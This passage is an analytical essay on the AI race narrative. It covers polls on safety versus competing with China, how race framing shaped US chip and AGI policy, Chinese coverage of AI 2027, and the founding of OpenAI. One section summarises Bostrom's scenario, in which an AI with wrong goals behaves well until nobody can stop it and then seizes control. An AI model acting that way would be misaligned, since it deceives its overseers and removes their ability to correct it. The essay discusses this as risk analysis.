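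A week later the institute surveyed another 1,023 likely voters, and two-thirds again ranked keeping AI from adversaries above faster innovation. In the AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026), its director concludes that voters put security first when it competes with commercial innovation. This finding supports export controls, but it is little evidence of whether voters want to race.

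The institute's questions about a ban show how much it matters which options respondents are given. The ban would outlaw AI systems more powerful than today's until research showed that they would be safe.

| Choice offered | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Ban or no regulation | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
| Ban or mandatory safety standards | Ban 21%, standards 66% |
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | Standards 78%, no regulation 8% |

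Support for the same ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was safety standards than when it was no regulation. People with consistent preferences could produce this result. Someone who ranks standards first, a ban second and no regulation last would side with the majority in all three comparisons. A pollster who offered only a ban or no regulation could truthfully report that 63% chose a ban, but readers would probably misunderstand what those people wanted.

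Some of the institute's other wording helped its case. For example, 84% of respondents agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should address it. The statement presents the risk as a fact, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them.

*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll in which AI guardrails were more popular than leading China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, which commissioned the poll, has an interest in the subject because it is a coalition of groups whose members' work AI threatens. The poll rated the two aims separately, so it doesn't show which one people would give up if they had to choose.

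### Varying several features at once

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between packages of features that the researchers combine at random, so they have to give up some features to get others.

Each participant compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed at either people's safety or technological innovation, was written by either governments or technology firms, and set either national or international rules. For example, someone might choose between national safety rules written by technology firms and international innovation rules written by governments. Because the combinations were random, the researchers could estimate how much each feature changed a proposal's chance of being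 picked.

The table gives those changes in percentage points. An asterisk marks estimates that could be due to chance.

| | Safety instead of innovation | Firms instead of governments | International instead of national |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All seven countries | +12.5 | −2.9 | +2.9 |
| United States | +16.8 | −2.8 | +0.4* |
| China | +1.3* | −10.5 | −4.0 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | −5.2 | +3.4 |
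| Germany | +21.0 | −5.7 | +4.2 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | +3.0* | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | +2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0* | −1.6* | +5.4 |

Across the seven countries, safety mattered more than the other two features combined. On average, people would accept rules that were written by companies and stopped at the border if those rules aimed at safety. Ratings alone would have hidden this preference, which appeared when participants had to choose between proposals. When they rated proposals one at a time on a seven-point scale, even the least popular combination averaged about 4.5, which is above the midpoint.

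Safety's advantage was also smaller than Gallup's 80% to 9% split might suggest. Both proposals in a pair had the same aim about 43% of the time, so the aim couldn't affect those choices. When the aims differed, an effect of 12.5 points means that people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time. Americans chose it about 65% of the time. Gallup asked only about speed and rules, while these participants had other features to weigh, and some paid little attention.

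Americans showed no clear preference for international rules, and Chinese participants preferred national ones. But when the AI Policy Institute told American voters that opponents of shared international safety standards feared China would continue without restrictions, 55% favoured the standards and 26% opposed them. Americans may favour international standards without giving them much weight when choosing between whole proposals. If so, their support would be a weak basis for a treaty like the one in *AI 2040*.

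Highly educated participants with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety. Its effect was 8.5 points smaller among them than among participants with none of these traits. Most officials are more like the first group.

None of the proposals mentioned falling behind China, though, so the experiment measured how people weigh safety against innovation, not against leadership in AI. The questions about AI in warfare came closest, since their introduction mentioned both battlefield advantages and arms races. The preference for safety was slightly stronger on those questions, at 13.7 points. A better test of the race narrative would add a fourth feature, the country's likely position relative to its rivals.

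### Consistent views or answers made by the question?

Some people value both leadership and caution. In the RAND survey, 72% rated American leadership at 6 or higher, and 78% rated monitoring the most capable AI systems for safety that highly, so at least half of the participants must have done both. In Gallup's survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries and 80% wanted to keep safety rules, so at least 59% held both views.

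These views conflict only if safety rules would make the United States lose its lead, and many people may doubt that they would. Similarly, participants in the 2018 arms-race experiment mostly didn't treat military investment and cooperation with China as alternatives. RAND's *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) also asked who should manage and operate increasingly capable AI. "None of the above" was the most common answer, but more than half of those who chose an arrangement picked a partnership, either between countries or between government and business. People who rated American leadership as more important were more likely to choose a multinational partnership over "none of the above".

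Support for basic rules also seems stable. By February 2025, 73% of Americans preferred mandatory safety measures and 7% preferred no regulation, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. The AI Policy Institute also conducted that poll, and when it asked a similar question in June 2026, the figures were 78% and 8%.

Whether people put caution ahead of leadership looks much less settled. The answer depended on the survey, and thinking about China moved many people towards speed. People are also unsure of basic facts about the race. In June 2026 Pew found that 12% of Americans thought the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI, 36% thought China was, and the rest thought the two were level or weren't sure. The same month, Dahlkamp reported a Public First poll in which just over half of Americans saw their country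 as the dominant AI power. Dominating an industry isn't quite the same as having the most advanced technology, but the results would probably not differ this much if people had firm opinions about the race.

AI is also a low priority for most voters. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. People who rarely think about a subject are more likely to base their answers on whatever the question brings to mind.

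Most Americans seem to want their country to lead in AI and to have safety rules, and they seem willing to accept slower progress to keep those rules. When surveys ask whether they would keep the rules even if China took the lead, the answers depend a lot on how the question is worded.

### Has the public taken up the race narrative?

RAND's survey didn't ask Americans to rank AI against other priorities, so it doesn't establish RAND's conclusion that they seem to agree with the White House that winning the AI race should be a top national priority. Respondents also rated safety monitoring higher than leadership, with 48% giving monitoring a 10, compared with 37% for leadership.

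People accept part of the race narrative that American officials use. Gallup found that 85% thought a global competition for the most advanced AI had begun. Some of the people Public First asked to explain their choices spoke of a race, and one compared AI to the space and nuclear races of the 1950s and 1960s. But most Americans don't conclude that speed should take priority over safety rules, at least until someone tells them that China would benefit. None of these surveys included a question about whether the winner would gain a lasting advantage, which is central to Aschenbrenner's argument.

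The polls also can't show where these opinions came from. RAND found that people who were more familiar with AI applications valued American leadership more but were no more worried about Chinese leadership, and suggested that the worry reflected broader attitudes to China. Someone who told Public First they didn't want "China ahead in anything" may not have read about AI. Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered American leadership extremely or very important. Republicans may have picked up this view from President Trump, or he may be saying what they already believed.

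Pollsters would need to ask the same people before and after publication, and find out who had read the document, to connect an opinion to *Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027*. Even then, the readers would have chosen to read it rather than being assigned to, as they would be in an experiment.

A national poll would probably miss even a strong effect on readers. If five million American adults read *AI 2027* and a fifth of them changed their minds about racing with China in the same direction, that would be one million of roughly 265 million adults. National opinion would shift by about 0.4 percentage points, which is less than the margin of error of about two points in Pew's survey.

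## Case histories of influence on government policy

A forecast can affect policy without changing public opinion, because a few officials decide which chips a country exports or which research it funds. Some of these officials have read the documents described above, but quoting a document doesn't mean they were persuaded by it. The most useful evidence of influence is timing, testimony from the officials who made the decision, language borrowed from the forecast, and policies that other explanations would not predict.

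Timing can rule out a possible influence on a policy decision. On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks, then the White House's leading adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). R1 gave Sacks a better argument for the decision but almost certainly did not influence it.

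Testimony is more direct, though people often misjudge what persuaded them, and officials may prefer to credit their own judgement.

When an official uses a phrase from an essay, this is stronger evidence that the essay influenced the official if the phrase is unusual. "Manhattan Project" is a very common phrase in Washington, so its use is weak evidence. Suppose a historian starts out 50% sure that an essay influenced an official, who then uses a phrase that would appear in 50% of speeches influenced by the essay and 40% of others. The historian should now be about 56% sure. If the phrase would appear in 20% of influenced speeches and only 1% of others, the historian should be about 95% sure.

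The remaining test of a document's influence is what officials would have done without it. A commission on rivalry with China will probably recommend competing with China whatever its members have read, so that recommendation is weak evidence that a document influenced them. The evidence is stronger if the commission recommends something it had no other reason to want.

### How the race narrative reached Washington

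In July 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to that plan. Soon afterwards, a sponsored article in The Atlantic by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. The plan may be the best example of a document that changed minds in Washington, although it was written for Chinese officials.

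Companies quickly began to use the narrative. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

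The narrative became official advice in 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that the United States was not prepared to compete. Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, and many of its members came from the industry. The commission called for more federal research money, a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

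The timing fits and the controls resemble what the commission had asked for, but several people who worked on the controls already held these views. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, names Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who became White House advisers. Their careers overlapped at the White House science office and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* reduces competition in AI to data, algorithms and computing power, and says policymakers give the first two enormous attention. Someone who accepts that analysis and wants to slow China down will naturally think of restricting its access to chips.

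These officials did not need the commission's report to persuade them, though it may have helped them persuade others. The controls probably resulted more from the appointment of a few people with a shared theory than from any text.

What happened to the commission's other advice supports this. The Pentagon's request for AI money more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but that was well short of a fivefold increase. The commission had also wanted a single White House body to direct competition in technology. Four years later, Schmidt's next organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project, was still asking for one in its *Gaps Analysis 2025 Report* (2025).

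General rivalry with China is the obvious alternative explanation. By 2022 American officials had spent years treating most new technologies as a competition, so they would probably have acted on AI without any report, though it is less clear that they would have focused on chips.

Concern about AGI spread through the Biden administration mainly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a month after the export controls on advanced chips. Officials increasingly believed that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage. *Situational Awareness* makes the same three claims, but it can't have caused the controls because it appeared 20 months after them.

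### One narrative, two chip policies

The Trump administration kept the race narrative and changed the policy on chips. The two positions look like this:

| | Withhold chips from China | Sell chips to China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prominent supporters | Biden's advisers, Anthropic | Sacks, the chip maker Nvidia |
| What winning means | Building AGI before China does | Getting the world to run on American technology |
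| When AGI will arrive | Possibly soon | Not soon |
| Expected effect of selling | China catches up faster | China keeps relying on American suppliers |

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by stating that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It calls for fewer regulations, faster construction of AI infrastructure and wide adoption of American technology. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the new priority as exporting an entire "American AI technology stack", from chips to models. By May 2026 the government had authorised exports of the H200, an advanced AI chip. This was only a partial reversal. Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) still counts cutting China off from the most advanced chipmaking machines as the strongest American move.

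People used DeepSeek's success to support conflicting policy arguments. Sacks cited it in favour of deregulation. Randall Schriver, a member of the commission that advises Congress on China, thought the timing was helpful because the new administration was considering tighter export controls. In a debate at Johns Hopkins University covered by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted the DeepSeek chief executive's complaint that the company's real problem was chip bans, not money. Gorman took this as evidence that the controls worked. Phenomenal World, by contrast, argues that the controls are at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

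The race narrative alone therefore can't explain which chip policy a government adopts. Beliefs about AGI seem to matter more. Selling China the chips to build AGI would be reckless if it is a few years away and the first country to build it wins permanently, but the sale looks like ordinary business with some strategic benefit if AGI is far off. So a forecast that changed an official's mind about when AGI will arrive could affect chip policy more than one that only repeated that China was a rival.

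Commercial interests could also explain the reversal. Biden's advisers had links to research centres funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. Several of Trump's advisers came from venture capital firms and technology companies with an interest in selling abroad. Transformer describes both networks and discloses that its main funder is the same foundation, which has since been renamed.

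### The race as a case against regulation

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that countries must give up safety oversight because the delay would let a rival win. Companies have made this argument often. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website telling Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year, a group funded by Meta ran advertisements on the same theme. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions to the government for the AI Action Plan and brought it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

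AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms race a critical asset for American AI companies because it brings them government patronage. This gives the companies a reason to spread the arms race narrative whether or not they believe it, but it doesn't show that they are insincere or that the narrative is false.

Abiri accepts that AI raises real security problems, and asks whether deregulation would solve them. For the sacrifice to make sense, three things must be true:

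1. The lead that a country gains through deregulation lasts.
2. Regulation slows innovation substantially.
3. The extra speed adds more to national security than the lost oversight takes away.

Against the first, Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Against the second, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. On the third, he argues that unregulated AI would give adversaries better tools for propaganda and cyberattacks, spread the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually produce systems that nobody controls.

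The shrinking gap is evidence against promises of a lasting lead, but it is weaker evidence against Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of a few months could be decisive once AI is doing AI research. It can also make racing seem more urgent, since a country two percent ahead has more reason to worry than one nine percent ahead.

The race narrative has had mixed results in legislatures. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but the warning about China was only one of many objections to the bill. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation said that the United States would lose the race without it. The House of Representatives passed the ban in 2025, but Congress never enacted it. Biden had also used the race narrative, yet he issued an executive order on AI that Sacks thought "hamstrung" American companies. So officials can believe in the race and still regulate AI, as most of the Americans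 polled want them to.

### Is China racing?

Critics also argue that the narrative misdescribes China. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, concentrates on getting AI into existing industries and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions only exploring "development paths" for general AI. China's government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state project would probably require. Some Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money. Zhipu AI had raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

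The 2017 plan is also less alarming than its reputation suggests. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) quotes the plan's goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation. It compares the plan's target of an AI industry worth about $190 billion in 2030 with a later market projection of $155 billion for China and $224 billion for the United States. The target describes a large industry, but AGI would be worth far more if it worked as its promoters expect.

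Experts outside these publications have reached similar conclusions. Participants in discussions reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) warned against describing the competition as a simple or symmetric race to AGI, since China puts more emphasis on spreading AI through its economy. In September 2026, Trump proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A month later, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung) still judged that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

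*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is the best-known version of the criticism. He calls the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He also worked on the research behind Transformer's article, so the paper and the article are not independent sources.

The most serious defenders of the narrative don't rely on China's published plans. Mark Kennedy, who directs an institute for strategic competition, argues in *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World* (2025) that China's laws force companies to share sensitive data with the state, and that its fusion of civilian and military research is driving an AI-powered build-up. He thinks the United States is right to restrict chips. His argument would hold even if no Chinese official had ever thought about AGI. Amodei's warning also concerns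 what China could do if it built powerful AI first, whatever it intends now.

Michael Kuiken, a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, went further and told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time with how advanced it was, and not to count on intelligence agencies to warn them. This is reasonable up to a point. A government can change its plans in a month, whereas a rival that has fallen behind may need years to catch up. But this reasoning makes the claim that there is a race almost impossible to refute, because a lack of evidence becomes another reason to expect a surprise. The "missile gap" of the Cold War grew out of a similar fear. According to Obsolete, the Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens.

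The evidence about Chinese policy counts heavily against the claim that China is already racing to AGI, but much less against Aschenbrenner, who wrote that China had not yet made a serious attempt and would do so once its leaders understood the stakes.

American policy may also influence whether they do. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which American controls lead China to retaliate, which leads to more controls. After the AI Action Plan came out, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai told the researcher Samm Sacks that its opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, but it describes how the two-state example could work in practice, with a statement in one capital weakening the advocates of restraint in the other. Alvin Wang Graylin, interviewed by Lindsay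 in *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, flatly rejects the belief that China would carry on if the United States slowed down, which neither government has tested.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its annual report on 19 November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* appeared. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Aschenbrenner had predicted and recommended something very similar, and some of his readers suspected a connection.

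The commission's report gives their suspicion some support. Obsolete found only a handful of references to AGI in its 793 pages, all in the passages recommending the programme, so the commission apparently did not get the idea from its own research on China. The report's definition of AGI also looks hasty, since it describes AGI as both equal to human ability and surpassing "the sharpest human minds at every task". Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong 2024), but the report contained no evidence for this.

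If the idea came from outside, though, Aschenbrenner was only one possible source. *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), the transcript of a U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission hearing, shows that Helberg opened the hearing on 1 February 2024, four months before the essays came out. Helberg also advised the head of Palantir, a company that sells AI to the military and had long warned about China. Altman had used the comparison with the Manhattan Project in 2017, and it also appeared in the 2018 experiment on arms-race messages.

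The commission's stated reasons are also ones that a China commission could have given for almost any important technology. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the commission argues that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power in its favour.

The best testimony comes from Kuiken, who said he had "put this idea on the table". In Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), he explains that AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to be the first mover. He does not mention Aschenbrenner, but that is weak evidence against Aschenbrenner's influence, because nobody asked him what he had been reading and Axios shortened the interview. Still, the word "everyone" suggests that he was responding to the whole industry.

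When asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one. Obsolete points out that the commission had no plan for controlling AGI. If the commissioners did take the idea from *Situational Awareness*, they kept its argument for a race but left out most of Aschenbrenner's concern with safety.

*Situational Awareness* probably made AGI a more familiar goal among people who already wanted to outpace China. The evidence doesn't establish that it changed any commissioner's mind or that the recommendation would have been different without it. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion headed *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, one commenter thought that Ivanka Trump's sharing of the essays might have mattered more than the commission, because her father puts so much weight on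 personal loyalty. This is a guess, and private influence of this kind would leave little public evidence even if it occurred.

The proposal itself made little progress. In February 2025 the commissioners were still circulating it among lawmakers and officials, while Congress was mostly busy with the budget. Kuiken said the project would consist of contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". Five months later, the administration chose a different approach in the AI Action Plan, which relied on private companies, with fewer rules and more government purchases.

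The Manhattan Project comparison lasted longer than the proposal. Foreign Policy's *Why Washington Fixates on AI* reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, also called for a Manhattan Project-like effort on AI. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* questions whether a project to make a handful of bombs is a good model for an organisation that would build AGI, though it concedes that the huge data centres Aschenbrenner describes are a closer parallel.

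### The vice-president reads "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* reached at least one very senior official. On 15 May 2025, six weeks after its publication, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat published a conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Six days later he published an interview with Vice-President JD Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Vance volunteered that he had "read the paper of the guy that you had on" but had not listened to the podcast. He didn't name the paper, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*.

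Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He said that if the United States paused and China didn't, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

Some readers saw Vance's remarks as proof that *AI 2027* had failed, because he had read about officials whose fear of China leads to disaster and still gave the same reason for not pausing. Others were encouraged that a vice-president had discussed losing control of AI and had not ruled out a pause.

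Judging either reading requires a record of what Vance thought before. GZERO Media reports that he had earlier favoured less regulation of AI and had described technology companies' warnings about existential risk as a lobbying tactic. In February 2025 he told a summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry. "I don't know" is a softer position than that. But Douthat was asking about an emergency, and Vance could have been unsure all along about a pause in one while opposing ordinary regulation.

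The rest of his answers show little influence from the scenario. He expected AI to make workers more productive, as cash machines had done for bank tellers, and to let truck drivers get more sleep. His deepest worry was that teenagers would prefer chatbots to each other. He also feared that AI could soon destroy cybersecurity or disrupt communications in space. These fears are closer to *AI 2027*, but not unique to it. He hoped that Pope Leo would provide the moral leadership on AI that he thought the American government could not.

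There is no sign that *AI 2027* changed government policy. The AI Action Plan, released two months later, promoted speed and dominance. In 2026 Vance was still arguing that America had to stay competitive with China while preventing AI from doing social harm, according to The Daily Wire's *JD Vance Lays Out Post-Trump Conservative Vision in Interview With Michael Knowles*. The scenario informed Vance and may have made him take the idea of a pause more seriously, but he didn't cite it to justify a decision.

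### What Chinese readers saw

China's government, the other one in the scenario, left no comparable testimony. At least nine Chinese-language articles, videos and discussions covered *AI 2027* in the first few days after it appeared, and most were by individual bloggers and technology enthusiasts.

The most prominent was an article by the technology outlet Xinzhiyuan, which also appeared on the financial site Sina Finance and the news site The Paper. It summarised the scenario in a timeline from late 2025 to December 2027 and removed every event involving China. Readers learned that an AI would surpass human researchers in September 2027, but not that China had stolen an earlier model or that fear of a Chinese rival led the Americans to continue developing AI.

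Other accounts of *AI 2027* differed in what they left out. One blogger described the Chinese espionage, using a nickname for China, but omitted the slowdown ending, which made the catastrophe look inevitable. A post that presented the scenario as science fiction covered the race, the theft and both endings faithfully, but had only 24 views two weeks later. Someone also posted 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, without the later part headed "Race with China".

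These omissions may be due to official instructions, cautious editors or writers protecting their accounts, and it isn't clear from the articles which. Some writers evidently copied each other, since several gave the length of the 71-page document as 76 pages.

The liveliest discussion was on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a thread about the forecast had more than 155,000 views. Many participants seem to have read the English original. They objected that it cast China as the villain, and some suspected that it was meant to influence American policy. A few responded that China should be tougher on the United States or take Taiwan. The scenario was meant to warn against a race, but it had made these readers more hostile. A handful of anonymous comments is very weak evidence of Chinese public opinion, and even weaker evidence of the government's views.

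Chinese authorities left the *AI 2027* website accessible, even though one of its endings describes the fall of the Communist Party. They may not have noticed or minded. Chinese censors tend to focus on material that could mobilise large numbers of people, and apart from the Zhihu thread, most of the coverage drew very small audiences.

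## Case history of the AI safety field's choice of remedies

The AI safety field was probably easier to influence than Washington because it was tiny when its best-known book came out. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each had a budget of about $1 million a year, and only a few other small groups worked on the subject.

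### The first system to pull ahead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), compared humanity's future position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. The central scenario has four steps:

1. AI that is about as capable as people becomes far more capable, perhaps very quickly.
2. The first project to get there could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world.
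3. A system with the wrong goals would have reason to behave well until nobody could stop it.
4. After that, nobody could correct its goals, so people must get them right beforehand.

If events go this way, a law passed after the first accident comes too late. The researchers on the leading project then decide the outcome, and their main task is alignment.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom did discuss other remedies, including monitoring and international collaboration, and he recommended holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. In a 2015 essay with the same title, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel even took him to want heavy regulation, perhaps with AI development restricted to a few government-approved researchers.

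Many people met the argument in a simpler form on the popular blog Wait But Why, whose 2015 posts described Bostrom as sorting all possible outcomes into two broad categories. GiveWell suggested the posts to anyone who wanted a shorter introduction than Bostrom's book. GiveWell's summary of what a donor could fund listed technical research; research in law, ethics, economics and policy; and education. The summary did not include slowing AI down, although a longer list of questions for policy centres mentioned mandatory regulation. The summary mattered because GiveWell's work on AI later passed to Open Philanthropy, which became the field's largest funder.

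Bostrom's book probably spread an existing priority more than it created one. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reports that it was a Times best-seller, and Brundage (2015) judged it clearer and more rigorous than earlier work on the subject. GiveWell's staff had already been discussing the risks for several years, and MIRI was working on alignment before the book appeared.

Governments might use advanced AI as a weapon, or upset nuclear deterrence because they feared a rival would use it that way. GiveWell noticed that this danger was getting much less analysis than loss of control. One of its advisers, Dario Amodei, called it one of the most serious and least studied risks, and nine years later he proposed a coalition of democracies.

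### From a warning to a company

Sam Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in an early 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He also called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic. He recommended government regulation in a second post, and by the end of the year he and Elon Musk had launched OpenAI.

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed better for someone other than Google to do it first, so he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later, he proposed holding back a letter on regulation until the new laboratory was under way, and Musk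 agreed (Tech Emails, *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*).

The belief that AI could kill everyone is a reason not to build it. To conclude that it should be built, Altman also had to believe that somebody would build it regardless, and to have a low opinion of whoever was likely to be first.

The emails are strong evidence that fear of AI helped motivate the founders, since they wrote them privately, before they had a company to defend, though Altman was writing to a possible donor who he knew shared the fear. The evidence that *Superintelligence* caused OpenAI is much weaker. Altman had read and admired it, but Musk has given other reasons for founding OpenAI. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* reports his testimony in 2026 that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI.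 In AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), he says he wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which had all the money, computers and talent.

Musk gave this testimony while suing Altman and OpenAI for abandoning their charitable mission, a suit that a jury later rejected (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). He therefore had a reason to stress his good intentions, but his old emails support what he said about Google. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes one from 2016 in which he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news.

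OpenAI's founders chose a remedy that doesn't follow from Bostrom's scenario. In an interview quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Musk said that having many AIs was probably better than having a few. Having many might prevent one company from dominating, but if the first superintelligence is likely to have the wrong goals, as in Bostrom's scenario, more competitors mean more chances of building it. By July 2026, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), Musk was saying that founding OpenAI had unintentionally sped up the race, which the founders had feared.

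### Why slowing down seemed unavailable

Researchers who built AI and researchers who feared it remained on friendly terms. In *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022), Scott Alexander imagined Exxon and Greenpeace as two equally beloved parts of one "fossil fuel community", and said AI safety worked like this. The piece also gave reasons against slowing AI down.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) answered these and other reasons she had heard for not trying to slow AI down. Her main complaint was that people applied a double standard, because they had spent a decade and a half on the wildly ambitious project of designing a safe superintelligence but dismissed delay because it would require coordinating a lot of people. She argued that the field should think about slowing down before rejecting it, though she didn't insist that it was right.

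Technologies are not always inevitable, since people have held back valuable ones out of caution. Grace's examples include nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year. Countries also came to avoid human gene editing without an explicit agreement. But a critic pointed out that governments kept building nuclear weapons while they slowed nuclear power, and AI may be more like the weapons.

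**Slowing down would lose an arms race.** Grace starts with a game in which building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. She then adds a 50% chance that any building destroys everything, which costs each player 10. One player's average results are:

| | The other holds back | The other builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Hold back** | 0 | −10 |
| **Build** | −1 | −6 |

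Each player now does best by copying the other, as in the trust game described earlier. With these payoffs, building is better whatever the other does if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and never better if it is above 90%. Grace concedes that the numbers are invented and that extinction would be far worse than losing 10 units. If extinction is counted as a loss of 100 units, the lower threshold falls to about 8%. The upper one stays at 90%, because a player whose rival is building already faces the whole risk. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could therefore sensibly favour a mutual halt, but favour building once sure that the rival would build.

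Grace also models players who divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, AI built without any safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival is racing, and would spoil 5% of the good outcomes if it won. A player who works only on safety is certain to lose the race, but half the benefit of the safety work passes to the rival. If that halves both risks, the chance of the best outcome rises from about 84% to 88%, so working only on safety is the better choice. The result depends on the rival using the safety research.

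Grace argues that people can coordinate without anything like a world government. Almost nobody eats sand, because it isn't in anyone's interest, and stigma prevents plenty of other behaviour without a treaty. If AI is likely to kill its makers, accurate information might be enough to stop them. This is less likely to work if AI is built in small steps. One reader observed that a system 1% better than the last is usually profitable and harmless, and that nobody knows which step is the fatal one. The same reader noted that a single laboratory that misjudges the risk can go ahead even if 99 others stop.

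Grace rejects the objection that slowing AI down would betray friends at AI companies. She thinks it gets the ethics backwards, since researchers have no right to endanger everyone and mostly don't want to. The objection also assumes that only the AI safety community could act, but legislators, journalists and governments outside the United States have no such friendships to protect. She adds that if America would slow down were it not for China, China is in a great position to propose a slowdown.

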